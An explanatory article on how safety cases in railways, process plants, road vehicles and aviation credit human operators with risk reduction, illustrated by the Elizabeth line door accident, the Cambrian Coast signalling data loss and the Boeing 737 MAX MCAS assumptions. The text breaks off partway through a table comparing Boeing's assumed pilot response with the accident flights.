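# Hidden safety duties of human operators and their loss under automation

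## How a safety case deals with a hazard

The safety of railways, airlines and process plants depends on both equipment and operators, the people who run or supervise a system while it works. For example, a train driver looks along the platform before pulling away, and a plant operator who hears that a pump sounds wrong goes to check it. An assigned duty is a safety task that a safety case, rule or procedure gives to a person. A tacit duty is one that people regularly perform although no document requires it. When automation takes over the visible part of a job, such as braking or steering, the person leaves or moves to a control room, which raises the question of what happens to these duties.

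How a safety case deals with a hazard depends largely on how engineers decide that a system is safe enough and on the stage at which they turn to a person for help.

### One hazard, from discovery to closure

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, it is a hazard if a train is free to move when its doors have closed on a passenger's hand, because the passenger may then be dragged, which would be an accident. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs how railways in the EU assess changes, defines risk as the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents together with the severity of the harm. A safety function is something the system must do to prevent a hazard or keep it from hurting anyone, such as holding the train still until every door has closed.

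Engineers keep a hazard log, which the European Commission calls a hazard record. For each hazard, the log gives the origin, the measures against it and the organisation that has to manage it. Under the Commission's rules, it must include all hazards. An entry opens when somebody identifies the hazard and closes when somebody shows that the measures are in place and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

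The doors of the class 345 trains on London's Elizabeth line make a good example, because an accident led investigators to take the whole arrangement apart. They belong to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the UK's independent investigator of railway accidents, and the details are in RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026). Three measures stand between a trapped passenger and a moving train:

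- Obstacle detection. Under the British and European standard for train doors, a door must detect a test bar 30 mm by 60 mm and reopen. A bar 10 mm by 50 mm goes undetected, and the doors close onto it. When a class 345 door detects something it opens, pauses and tries again up to three more times, after which it stays open and a display in the cab shows the driver which door is at fault.
- The traction interlock. A switch at each door registers that the door has closed, and a circuit withholds power from the motors until every switch has done so.
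- The driver's final check. The driver looks at camera images of the platform and makes sure that nobody is caught in the doors or touching the train. Under the national rule book the driver must not rely on the interlock light alone.

According to RAIB, a small adult hand is 75 mm high, with fingers 18 mm thick. The fingers are thinner than the bar the doors have to detect, so a hand can be caught between closed doors while the interlock circuit is complete and power is available. Of the three measures, only the driver's check covers this case.

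A log entry for this hazard could still properly be closed. It would list detection for thick objects, the interlock for open doors and the driver's check for anything thinner, with the company running the trains named as the owner of the driver's check. The hazard still exists after the entry is closed, because "closed" means that someone has accepted the set of measures, including the driver's check.

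The set failed on 24 November 2024, when a driver at Ealing Broadway obtained the interlock and applied power three seconds later. The train dragged a passenger by the hand for about 12 metres before another passenger and a member of the platform staff pulled them free.

The log feeds into the safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for a British defence laboratory. In these templates, a case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers split it into smaller claims until each can be checked directly against evidence. A claim without support counts as an assumption. The templates also have a place for "defeaters", which are reasons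 to doubt a claim, such as tests that covered too little or a hazard that the analysts missed.

One small claim about the doors would be that they detect a 30 mm bar, and a workshop test can settle that. Another would be that the driver sees a trapped hand. The evidence for this claim is a written procedure, training records, observed trips and a survey of the camera views, and it depends much more on the setting. In 2020 the infrastructure company, Network Rail, put up a new waiting room at Ealing Broadway that stood at least 0.7 metres nearer the platform edge than the old one. RAIB could find no reassessment of the driver's cameras afterwards. On the night of the accident, passengers had bunched up in the narrowed stretch beside the door involved, and RAIB thinks this may explain why the driver did not see the hand. A crowd in front of the camera is what Bloomfield and colleagues call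 a defeater, even though the doors themselves had not changed.

### The order of preference among remedies

Safety engineers rank the remedies for a hazard in order of preference. The US military's standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882C*, puts designing for minimum risk first, followed by adding safety devices, providing warning devices, and finally developing procedures and training. The order is usually shortened to three steps: remove the hazard, add an engineered protection, rely on a procedure. *System Safety Precedence*, an AcqNotes guide for people in US defence procurement, puts procedures last because they are open to human error and suffer when staff leave. A written warning cannot be the only remedy for the two most severe classes of hazard without a specific waiver.

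Eliminating the door hazard would require a door that a person could always pull free from. The class 345 partly achieves this with soft seals, which let a passenger pull out a strap or a coat hem without much force. Obstacle detection, the interlock and sensitive door edges are engineered protections. A sensitive edge, fitted to some London Underground fleets, detects a thin object in a closed door and stops the train from starting. The alarm that sounds as the doors close is a warning device, and the driver's check is the procedure. The alarm is a rather weak warning, since research cited by RAIB found that two-thirds of the passengers interviewed did not take it to mean "stand back".

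So much depends on the last item partly because of timing. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, awarded the contract for the trains in February 2014. A revised door standard that covered sensitive edges came out in April 2015, when production had already begun. Crossrail, the company that built the line, had considered an active system that would respond to a trapped object, but left it out of the specification because it worried that the technology was immature and would make the trains less reliable. It judged that platform cameras would be adequate, along with platform edge doors (a second set of doors, on the platform itself) in the central tunnels. Transport for London could not find any design risk assessment of the options for door detection.

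In May 2023, years after the fleet was complete, the company running the trains, MTR Elizabeth line, assessed the risks of dispatching them from that platform. The assessors identified the risk of trapping someone who tries to board as the doors close, and their remedy was for drivers to make sure nothing was in the way. They rated the risk of dragging a passenger because a driver had not followed the dispatch process as high, then lowered it to medium because of driver training.

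It is hard to see what else they could have done quickly. The fleet has 70 trains of nine cars, with three doorways on each side of a car, which makes 3,780 doorways. Changing the door edges means design work, tests, approvals and trains out of service, and probably a negotiation over who pays. For a new line in a procedure, somebody has to write it and brief the drivers, which the company can do without asking the manufacturer. The procedure requires a few seconds of close attention at every stop for as long as the trains run, but that time never appears in the budget of the project that created it. Because a procedure takes little work from the people who choose it, and can still be added when everything else is fixed, they tend to use one for whatever the engineering leaves unresolved.

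*Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) describes the same drift across the rail industry. A supplier's safety case places conditions, called safety-critical application conditions, on whoever uses the product. Where technology cannot meet a condition, it passes to people and usually becomes a task in the rule book. The British manual that collects the rules for train drivers is 948 pages long.

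Relying on a procedure is sometimes reasonable. A sensor that keeps stopping full trains for no reason creates its own problems, and Crossrail's caution may have been justified when it set the specification. That caution is harder to defend now. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2026), a review of platform-edge accidents, reports that other companies have bought trains of the same family with sensitive edges or anti-drag systems. RAIB wants both to be used more widely, particularly on new trains, because an engineered remedy is cheapest when companies are specifying and ordering them.

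### Safety integrity levels

Once engineers have given a safety function to equipment, they have to decide how reliable the equipment must be. The safety integrity level, or SIL, grades this from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. It counts only dangerous failures. An interlock that keeps a train standing with all its doors shut has failed, but safely; one that supplies power with a door open has failed dangerously. The general standard for such equipment, IEC 61508, sets these limits for functions that work continuously or very often:

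| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | One failure per unit in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

These figures in years assume one unit running without a break, but a fleet accumulates hours faster and so has dangerous failures more often. Seventy trains running eighteen hours a day accumulate about 460,000 hours in a year. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would then give four or five dangerous failures a year, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ would give one in roughly 2,200 years. For functions that act only rarely, the standard instead grades the chance of failure each time they are needed, from between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1 to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at SIL 4.

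The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the control of urban railways (IEC, 2025) leaves the safety integrity level (SIL) of each function to a risk analysis of the particular line. To set it, the analysts start from the accident rate they can tolerate and work back through the other protections, including any credit, which is the reduction in risk they count because they expect a person to act.

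The SIL scale applies to equipment, so a driver who spends three seconds checking four camera images has no SIL. The European Commission sets similar thresholds for railways, with "improbable" at no more than 10⁻⁷ failures per operating hour and "highly improbable" at no more than 10⁻⁹, and its definition of a technical system also excludes human operators and their actions. The hazard log can therefore list, for the same hazard, an interlock with a demonstrated failure rate and a driver's glance without one.

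### Grades of automation

Railways use the grade of automation (GoA) to describe how much of the work they have moved from people to equipment. It runs from 0, driving on sight, to 4, with no staff on the train. *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023), by EUG, an association of European railways, derives the grades from how a railway divides responsibility for given functions between staff and technical systems. Erskine and Milburn summarise four basic functions: driving, watching the track, watching passengers get on and off, and handling disruption.

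| Grade | Driving | Watching the track | Watching passenger transfer | Handling disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0, on sight | Driver | Driver | Driver or other staff | Driver and other staff |
| GoA1, non-automated | Driver, under automatic protection | Driver | Driver or platform staff | Driver and platform staff |
| GoA2, semi-automated | Equipment, once the driver starts it | Driver | Driver or platform staff, with some equipment | Driver and platform staff, with equipment |
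| GoA3, driverless | Equipment | Equipment | Attendant or platform staff, with equipment | Attendant or platform staff, with equipment |
| GoA4, unattended | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment, with staff in a control centre or sent to the train |

*Automated metros*, by the international association of public transport companies (UITP), uses a tram in street traffic as its example of Grade of Automation 0 (GoA0). London's Docklands Light Railway, where an attendant closes the doors, is at GoA3. UITP counted 80 lines at GoA4 by the end of 2020.

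Automatic train protection enforces limits on speed and movement, while automatic train operation drives the train. Erskine and Milburn class automatic train protection as SIL 4. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) states that automatic train operation is not a safety-critical system and assigns any safety requirement that arises from it to other systems, such as train protection. The driving software does not have to be safety-critical because the protection system will stop the train if the software drives it badly. Neither system checks for a hand caught in a door. On the Elizabeth line, the driver closes the doors, makes the final check and starts the train in the automatic central section, just as on the manual stretch through Ealing Broadway. Moving from GoA1 to GoA2 automates the driving but leaves the door check with the driver.

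At the higher grades, equipment also has to take over the watching. Metros manage this largely by controlling their surroundings. Erskine and Milburn list intruder detection and video analysis for the track, and platform screen doors for both the track and the passengers. This is much harder on an open main line, with level crossings and long unfenced stretches. EUG includes its GoA3 and GoA4 requirements for information only, as work in progress.

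The formal scale and actual practice differ on who handles disruption. For GoA4, EUG assigns degraded and emergency situations to automatic train operation and external systems, and lists no person. Erskine and Milburn report that on unattended metros this work is done by staff in the control centre or staff who can reach the train quickly. Niels Brandenburger, a human factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, argues in the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation* that main lines will still need such people, because automating every possible state of a railway would cost too much and the hardest states are those in which the protection system itself is unavailable.

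A grade of automation specifies who performs four broad functions, each of which includes several duties. Erskine and Milburn list the hazards that the driver of a main-line train deals with: trespassers, animals, lineside fires, floods and snow, road vehicles, people working on the track, and faults in the infrastructure or the train. A railway that moves to GoA4 has to reassign the duty of dealing with each hazard, and it can reassign only the duties it knows about.

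## Safety duties that a safety case assigns to people

Analysts assign a numerical credit to many of the safety duties that a railway or plant knows about, based on how much the expected action reduces risk. If a dangerous fault occurs once a year and the person on duty deals with it nine times out of ten, the analysts count one accident in ten years instead of one a year. The credit is a factor of ten, so the equipment can fail ten times as often as it could without that person, for the same overall risk.

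Industries credit people's actions in different ways. Process plants multiply by the chance that the person fails, and railways allow the equipment a higher failure rate. Carmakers sort drivers' ability to cope into classes, while aviation authorities let manufacturers assume, under certain conditions, that the crew will succeed.

### Process plants: the operator as a layer of protection

Refineries and chemical plants estimate accident frequency most openly, using a method called layer of protection analysis. Analysts use it alongside IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. For each accident scenario, they estimate how often it starts, list the safeguards that could each stop it independently, and multiply the starting frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed.

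For example, a vessel's pressure controller might fail once in 10 years and let the pressure rise. An alarm then sounds in the control room, and the operator has to shut off the feed. If the feed is not shut off, a relief valve should open.

| Step | Chance or frequency | Running total per year |
|---|---|---|
| The controller fails | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 10 |
| The operator's response to the alarm fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
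| The relief valve fails to open | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

With all three lines in place, the vessel bursts or leaks once in 10,000 years. Without the operator, the rate is 1/10 × 1/100, or once in 1,000 years, even though the controller and the valve have not changed. If the company tolerates no more than 1 in 10,000 a year, it now has to reduce the risk tenfold in some other way. An automatic shutdown at SIL 1 would do this, but it would need its own sensor, logic and valve, and the company would have to test them for as long as the plant runs.

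The 1 in 10 chance of failure covers every step between the rising pressure and the closed feed valve. The alarm has to sound, the operator has to notice and understand it, and the valve has to move. Practitioners applying IEC 61511 count this response as protection only if it meets certain conditions.

The most important condition is independence. If one pressure sensor serves both the controller and the alarm, a sensor stuck at a low reading will cause the controller to raise the pressure and will also keep the alarm silent. Suppose this accounts for one in five controller failures. The operator's response then fails in all of those cases and in a tenth of the rest, or 28% overall, and the vessel fails about once in 3,600 years instead of once in 10,000. Analysts also cannot count an operator whose own mistake started the event, or count the same person twice because two alarms sound.

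The operator must also have enough time to respond. Analysts check that the interval between the alarm and the point of no return is longer than the time a person needs to notice, diagnose and act, plus the time the plant needs to respond. A common rule of thumb is at least ten minutes for an action from the control room, and longer when somebody has to walk to a valve. The company also has to train operators in a written response to that particular alarm, make sure someone is always there to hear it, and test the alarm regularly.

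The standard also lets a company claim a risk reduction of no more than a factor of ten for protection that runs through the ordinary control system, which includes most alarms. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, advises against claiming a failure probability below 1 in 100 for an operator's response, however good the alarm is. The 1 in 10 figure is a convention, and few plants have measured their own operators against it. It is still a modest claim, and the worksheet shows exactly how much of the safety depends on a person.

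### Rail: from a supplier's condition to a rule

In railway signalling, the duty often starts with a supplier. Suppliers in Europe work to EN 50129, the standard for safety-related electronic signalling, whose Dutch edition is NEN's *Railway applications* (2018). If a product cannot fully meet a safety requirement by itself, the supplier must write an application condition. For each condition, the supplier must name at least one hazard that could arise, or become much more likely, if nobody meets the condition. If the supplier cannot name one, either it is not an application condition or the supplier missed a hazard in the analysis.

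An axle counter makes a simple example. It counts the wheels that enter and leave a section of track, and when the numbers match it reports the section as clear. After a power cut it may have lost the count, so somebody has to make sure by other means that the section is empty before a signaller resets it. Using the headings in the standard's template, the supplier might write:

| Heading | Entry |
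|---|---|
| Title | Reset after loss of power |
| Origin | Hazard analysis of the axle counter |
| Hazard | The signalling shows an occupied section as clear |
| Receiver | The company that runs the line |
| Text | Before a reset, confirm that no vehicle is in the section |
| Verification | Inspect the signallers' instructions and training records |

The condition may pass through several companies. One firm makes the axle counter for any railway, another builds it into a type of signalling system, and a third installs that system at a particular station. According to NEN, each must show evidence that it has met the conditions it received, or pass them on, wholly or in part. Those that matter for continued safe operation end up with the company that runs or maintains the railway. A product for general use tends to come with more conditions, because its supplier does not know what customers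 will do with it.

This is how conditions end up as tasks in the 948-page British drivers' manual. Many of its rules have nothing to do with any supplier, and drivers usually cannot tell from a rule itself whether a safety case depends on it. A fully autonomous railway has nobody to give such tasks to, and Erskine and Milburn conclude that the system must perform every function itself.

Some duties do not appear in the list of conditions because the standard does not require a supplier to write a condition when users already avoid the hazard by following general laws or rules. This exemption is sensible, because safety cases would otherwise repeat much of the rule book. But a product can then depend on existing driver behaviour that its safety case does not mention, and a later change to the rule may remove a protection that the supplier was counting on.

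Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, warned that using such conditions can easily lead to difficulties. The standard's examples of what to avoid include conditions that are impossible or unreasonable to apply, and conditions that people wrongly believe they have applied. A new edition came out in May 2026, but the main changes listed in the foreword of BSI's *Railway Application* (2026) concern matters such as tests, tools and cybersecurity. The 2018 edition remains a British standard until May 2029.

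EN 50129 governs how a duty travels. How much credit it can carry is easier to see in Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), from an EU partnership for railway research. The analysts examined software for automatic train operation (ATO) at GoA3 and GoA4, including a module that takes over the driver's and attendant's reactions to incidents. They began with the worst accident that a failure could cause:

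| Possible accident | Tolerable failures per hour, before any credit | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| At least one death, very few people affected | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Injuries but no deaths | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Possible minor injury | 10⁻⁵ | Basic integrity, below SIL 1 |

Next, the analysts looked for barriers outside the software. A barrier can be technical, such as automatic train protection; human, such as a check by staff; or physical, such as level track, on which a train without its brake on will not roll away. Each barrier raises the tolerable failure rate of the software. Suppose a software failure could kill many people, but a member of staff would catch it nine times out of ten. The limit then rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, and the software needs SIL 3 instead of SIL 4. If staff caught it 99 times out of 100, SIL 2 would be enough. The analysts based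 the credit for a person on the kind of task, the working conditions and the level of stress.

They also turned the human barriers into application conditions for whoever runs the train. For example, at GoA3 the attendant checks that the train is empty at the end of passenger service. At GoA4 other staff check this before the train goes to the depot, and if no staff are available, the train must have cameras.

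The results give some idea of how much safety depended on the driver. Europe's Rail derived a final limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which is SIL 4, for the software function that emulates the driver's actions. The designers had assumed that the module that drives the train could stay at basic integrity, partly to keep it compatible with GoA2, where a driver sits in the cab. The analysts could not confirm that this was enough for trains without a driver, and found that some of the module's functions needed a SIL. They suggested several solutions, such as extra barriers or supervision by a more reliable module.

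Existing standards can rely on a driver for safety without quantifying the driver's contribution. Under European rules, a passenger alarm alerts the driver, and the brakes come on if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm within ten seconds. Much of the rule's safety depends on the driver's judgment, because a driver who knows that the train is on fire in a tunnel can override the brakes and keep going. Europe's Rail points out that a driverless train may have no contact with the control centre when the alarm is raised, so an unanswered alarm could stop the train in the tunnel.

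A safety analysis can also give a driver too much credit. Erskine and Milburn observe that drivers often notice a hazard on the line too late to avoid an incident. A heavy train may need a kilometre or more to stop, so even an alert driver who sees a car on a level crossing 300 metres ahead can do little except sound the horn and brake. Braking may make the collision less severe, but an analysis that credits the driver with preventing it overstates what is lost when automation replaces the driver.

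### Road vehicles: how many drivers could cope

Carmakers' safety analyses count on the actions of people who have never heard of those analyses. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, analysts combine a fault with a driving situation and rate how badly the result could hurt people (severity), how often the situation occurs (exposure), and the estimated ability of drivers or others at risk to avoid the harm (controllability).

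| Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| S0: no injuries | E0: incredible | C0: controllable in general |
| S1: light or moderate injuries | E1: very low probability | C1: at least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| S2: severe injuries, survival probable | E2: under 1% of driving time | C2: 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| S3: fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | E3: 1% to 10% of driving time | C3: fewer than 90% avoid harm |
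| | E4: over 10% of driving time | |

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives the levels in a table, but when all three ratings are 1 or higher, engineers can get the same answer by adding the digits. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum means that no ASIL is needed and ordinary quality management is enough.

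If a fault makes the power steering turn the wheels by itself on a fast road, people could die, so its severity is rated S3. Cars spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is rated E4. The remaining rating, controllability, depends on whether the driver can hold the car in its lane.

| Controllability | Sum | Required level | Target for random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
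| C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ per hour |

Lowering the rating from C3 to C2 allows the hardware to fail ten times as often. Lowering it from C2 to C1 keeps the same hardware target but relaxes other design and testing requirements. Engineers can legitimately justify a lower rating, for instance by limiting the steering motor's force so that an ordinary driver can overpower it. This makes the car safer, provided that somebody has their hands on the wheel. If nobody is there to steer and no other system can correct the fault, the rating returns to C3 and the same steering needs ASIL D.

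Showing that drivers can cope with a fault is much harder than assigning a controllability class. The standard's guidance describes a test with 20 drivers. If all 20 keep control, the result supports a controllability of about 85% with 95% confidence, because if only 85% of drivers could cope, 20 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. Under the guidance, this counts as reasonable evidence for C2, even though C2 starts at 90%. To support the 99% needed for C1 with the same confidence, a carmaker would have to test about 300 drivers without a failure. Few carmakers will run such a test for each fault and situation, so a C1 rating usually depends on expert judgement. The ratings also assume a driver who is fit to drive, has a licence and takes due care.

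*Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) treats human control as a primary basis for dealing with hazards in cars. A workshop that Monkhouse ran on automated driving identified a need to re-examine controllability when driver and machine share control. This need arises well before cars stop needing a driver. In a car that steers itself for an hour at a time, the person in the driver's seat may still be fit, licensed and legally responsible, but slower to catch a steering fault than drivers in a test who had been steering all along.

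### Aviation: the crew that is assumed to respond

Makers of large passenger aircraft have to show that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it is. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its rule on this, section 25.1309, in 2024 and issued new guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, that brings it closer to the rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both use the same limits:

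- A major failure, which noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour).
- A hazardous failure, which may kill or seriously injure a few people on board, has a limit of 10⁻⁷.
- A catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, has a limit of 10⁻⁹.

The manufacturer takes credit for the crew's response when it decides which class a failure belongs to. For example, a trim motor might keep running by itself and push the nose down. If the pilots did not respond, the aircraft would dive into the ground, which is catastrophic. But the pilots can feel the control forces change, see the trim wheel turning and switch the motor off. If the manufacturer expects them to do so in time, with a few minutes of heavy workload, it can class the failure as major. The allowed probability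 then rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, so the motor may run away 10,000 times as often.

The size of this step is easy to miss because the calculation includes no probability that the pilots fail. FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E, says analysts may set the probability of the right action at one if the crew can recognise the failure and the response does not overload them. If one crew in 100 reacted too late, 10⁻⁵ runaways per hour would lead to 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 runaways, whereas a refinery operator typically gets credit for succeeding nine times out of ten.

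Some of the difference is justified. An airliner has two pilots at the controls who practise emergencies in simulators, and a runaway trim motor is more obvious than one alarm among many. FAA and EASA guidance for large aircraft also limits when manufacturers can take credit for the crew's response. The crew must be able to deal with the failure without exceptional skill or strength, and without compromising their other safety tasks. The assumed response must agree with service experience and human factors evaluations (studies of how real crews behave). The manufacturer must also put the procedure in the flight manual unless the action is part of normal airmanship.

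Some safety tests include a set delay before the person responds. To test an autopilot fault in cruise, for instance, the test pilot waits three seconds after a pilot would recognise the fault before starting to recover. In manoeuvring flight the delay is one second. These delays make a test repeatable, but a test pilot already knows that a fault is coming and which one it is. In service, a crew may first have to work out which of several warnings matters. Boeing's assumptions about pilot response in certifying the 737 MAX proved wrong in two fatal accidents.

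### Where the duty is written down

All four industries therefore record the duties their safety cases rely on, but usually in a technical analysis that the people who perform them have no reason to read.

| Industry | What the credit changes | Where analysts record it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | The calculated accident frequency | Layer of protection worksheet | The company that runs the plant |
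| Rail | The failure rate the equipment may have | Hazard log and list of application conditions | The supplier, and in part the railway company |
| Road vehicles | The ASIL | Hazard analysis and risk assessment | The carmaker or its supplier |
| Aviation | The class of the failure | System safety assessment | The aircraft manufacturer |

A person assigned a safety duty receives only an instruction, and a driver often receives nothing. A signaller learns to check the section before a reset, and an operator learns to shut off the feed when a certain alarm sounds. Neither needs to know that a safety calculation depends on the action. An engineer who later automates the job does need to know this, but may have only the instructions and a description of the tasks to work from. The instruction to shut off the feed looks the same whether the calculation includes a tenfold risk reduction for it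 or none.

Passing the analysis on is difficult, even when people are looking for it. Europe's Rail set up a team to collect the results of earlier projects on automatic trains, including the constraints that those projects had exported to others. In *ATO GoA3/4 Specifications review documentation* (2023), the team reports that the documents were incomplete and that confidentiality prevented their authors from sharing them. The team had to start with public versions that were often out of date, although it could question the authors directly.

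Before the 2025 analysis of driverless trains, an earlier project had identified many of the hazards and given the list to the designers, but the two groups had hardly any other contact. The designers followed up only some of the points, and Europe's Rail found that safety gaps visible in version 0.3.0 of the specification were still there in version 1.0.0. In the 2025 analysis, the credit for each human barrier is in a spreadsheet separate from the main report, and the method for calculating it is in a third document.

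These projects were publicly funded, in a single field and only a few years apart, and both sides had safety specialists. A contractor who automates a control room fifteen years after the plant opened will probably have less information. The worksheet may belong to a different department or a previous owner. Unless someone thinks to hand it over, the contractor can meet every requirement in the contract and still remove a tenfold reduction in risk.

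## Why an assigned duty can fail in practice

A safety calculation can also be wrong while the person is still at work, if it counts on an action that nobody in that position could reliably perform. A person can carry out an assigned duty only under four conditions:

- Independent information. Whatever the person looks at must not fail together with the thing they are checking.
- A recognisable cue, with time to act. Something has to show the person that action is needed, and which action, early enough for it to help.
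- Capacity. The person must be able to do this on top of everything else that needs doing at that moment.
- Sustained attention. The person must still be watching when the rare event comes.

The conditions overlap, since a crew facing many alarms at once will also struggle to pick out the one that matters. But official investigators have examined in detail at least one clear failure of each condition.

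### Independent information: the Cambrian Coast line

Since 2011, trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales have run without trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre, in the control centre at Machynlleth, radios each train its permission to move and its maximum speed. The driver sees the limit on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces it. Temporary speed restrictions reach the train in the same way, so no signs beside the track mark them.

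In October 2017 the line had seven temporary restrictions, all at level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. The radio block centre stored them in volatile memory, which loses its contents in a restart. The centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, in situations its programmers had not foreseen. After each restart a second computer system, GEST, had to resend the restrictions.

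RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes a design that relied on a signaller to make up for a shortfall in software integrity. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST to safety integrity level (SIL) 2, but the European specification required SIL 4 for the speed limits sent to trains. After a restart, the signaller compared the reloaded speed restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list and, if they matched, clicked a button that let trains run again. SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure rate 100 times lower than SIL 2, so the signaller would have had to catch about 99 of every 100 failed reloads.

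The comparison is useful only if the screen shows the restrictions that the radio block centre holds. In GEST, a single software thread, the "Operation thread", sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and passed the centre's replies to the screen. When the radio block centre restarted just after 23:00 on 19 October, this thread was not working, probably because of a corrupted database, so the restrictions never arrived. The screen still showed the data from before the restart, with green flags confirming that every restriction was in force. GEST also had an automatic comparison that should have disabled the button, but the same fault left it enabled. At about 23:19 the signalling staff let normal running resume.

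A very alert signaller might have noticed that the green flags all reappeared together after this fault, whereas after a normal restart they come back one by one as each restriction loads. But nobody had asked signallers to watch the order of the flags. In RAIB's tests, the fault also produced an error message on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. Neither the training nor the manual mentioned it.

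Passenger trains started at 07:17 the next morning, and the first three drivers over the line reported nothing. At about 10:02 the fourth driver went through a 30 km/h speed restriction at about 80 km/h, and then reported a fault with the display. Nobody was hurt.

The rule book requires drivers to read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice and to report any that are missing from the display. The designers did not count this check as a safeguard, because the automatic supervision was supposed to be enough. RAIB suggests that drivers rely so heavily on the display that it may override what they remember from the notice. Even so, the fourth driver found a failure that the signallers could not have detected, and was able to do so because the notice was independent of GEST.

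Even an occasional shared fault removes most of the credited risk reduction, as it does when one pressure sensor serves both a controller and its alarm. If one failed reload in ten also froze the screen, signallers who caught 99 in 100 of the rest would still miss about 11% of all failed reloads, and would reduce the risk ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

Ansaldo adapted the same software for a new high-speed line in eastern France, where track maintenance staff enter the restrictions at a terminal some distance from the signallers. A human check after every restart would have required the signallers to ask the maintenance staff to verify the list and unlock the system. To avoid this, the designers moved the restrictions into non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents through a restart. The list then did not need checking after a restart, because it was not reloaded.

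In France the visual check was awkward, so the engineers removed the need for it. According to RAIB, the Cambrian line could have had the same change even after it opened. Ansaldo thought this unnecessary because the signallers' visual check already dealt with restarts. The check was easy to arrange in Wales because the terminal stood between the two signallers' desks, so the weakness remained.

The approval process did not catch this either. There was no requirement for the screen's data to take a different path from the upload. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain, who wrote the program, probably did not know that the signaller's check depended on separate paths. The Cambrian safety case also relied on documents for the French system, whose design was still changing. The independent assessor asked to see a full assessment of the French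 version, but accepted a review by the French railway company and closed the point before that system had entered service.

RAIB made five recommendations. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) reports on two of them for the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo, added non-volatile memory, so the system now retains restrictions through a restart to safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4). The change has been in use since May 2022, four and a half years after the incident, and tests showed that it eliminates the 2017 failure. The regulator closed that recommendation in March 2024, along with one on learning from software failures, which had led to a public library of case studies. A third recommendation, on the customer's role in buying safety-critical software, led to a new industry standard, RIS 0745.

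### A recognisable cue with time to act: the Boeing 737 MAX

The signallers on the Cambrian line had no sign of trouble, whereas the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had many signs at once. Boeing had assumed that the pilots would immediately identify the right one.

The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It acted when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from one was enough. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

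According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed an unwanted activation as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it expected the pilots to respond in time. It assumed that they would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and would trim against it at once. Boeing also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out a memorised procedure: hold the control column firmly, set two cut-out switches to disconnect the electric trim, and trim by hand.

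Boeing had pilots test this in a simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faults that could cause this movement. In the accidents, a false sensor reading caused the movement and also affected other instruments. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the speeds and altitudes on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, with an alert for each. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment covered this combination.

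| Flight | What the pilots did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Trim against the movement at once; if it continues, set the cut-out switches and trim by hand | Steady, level flight |
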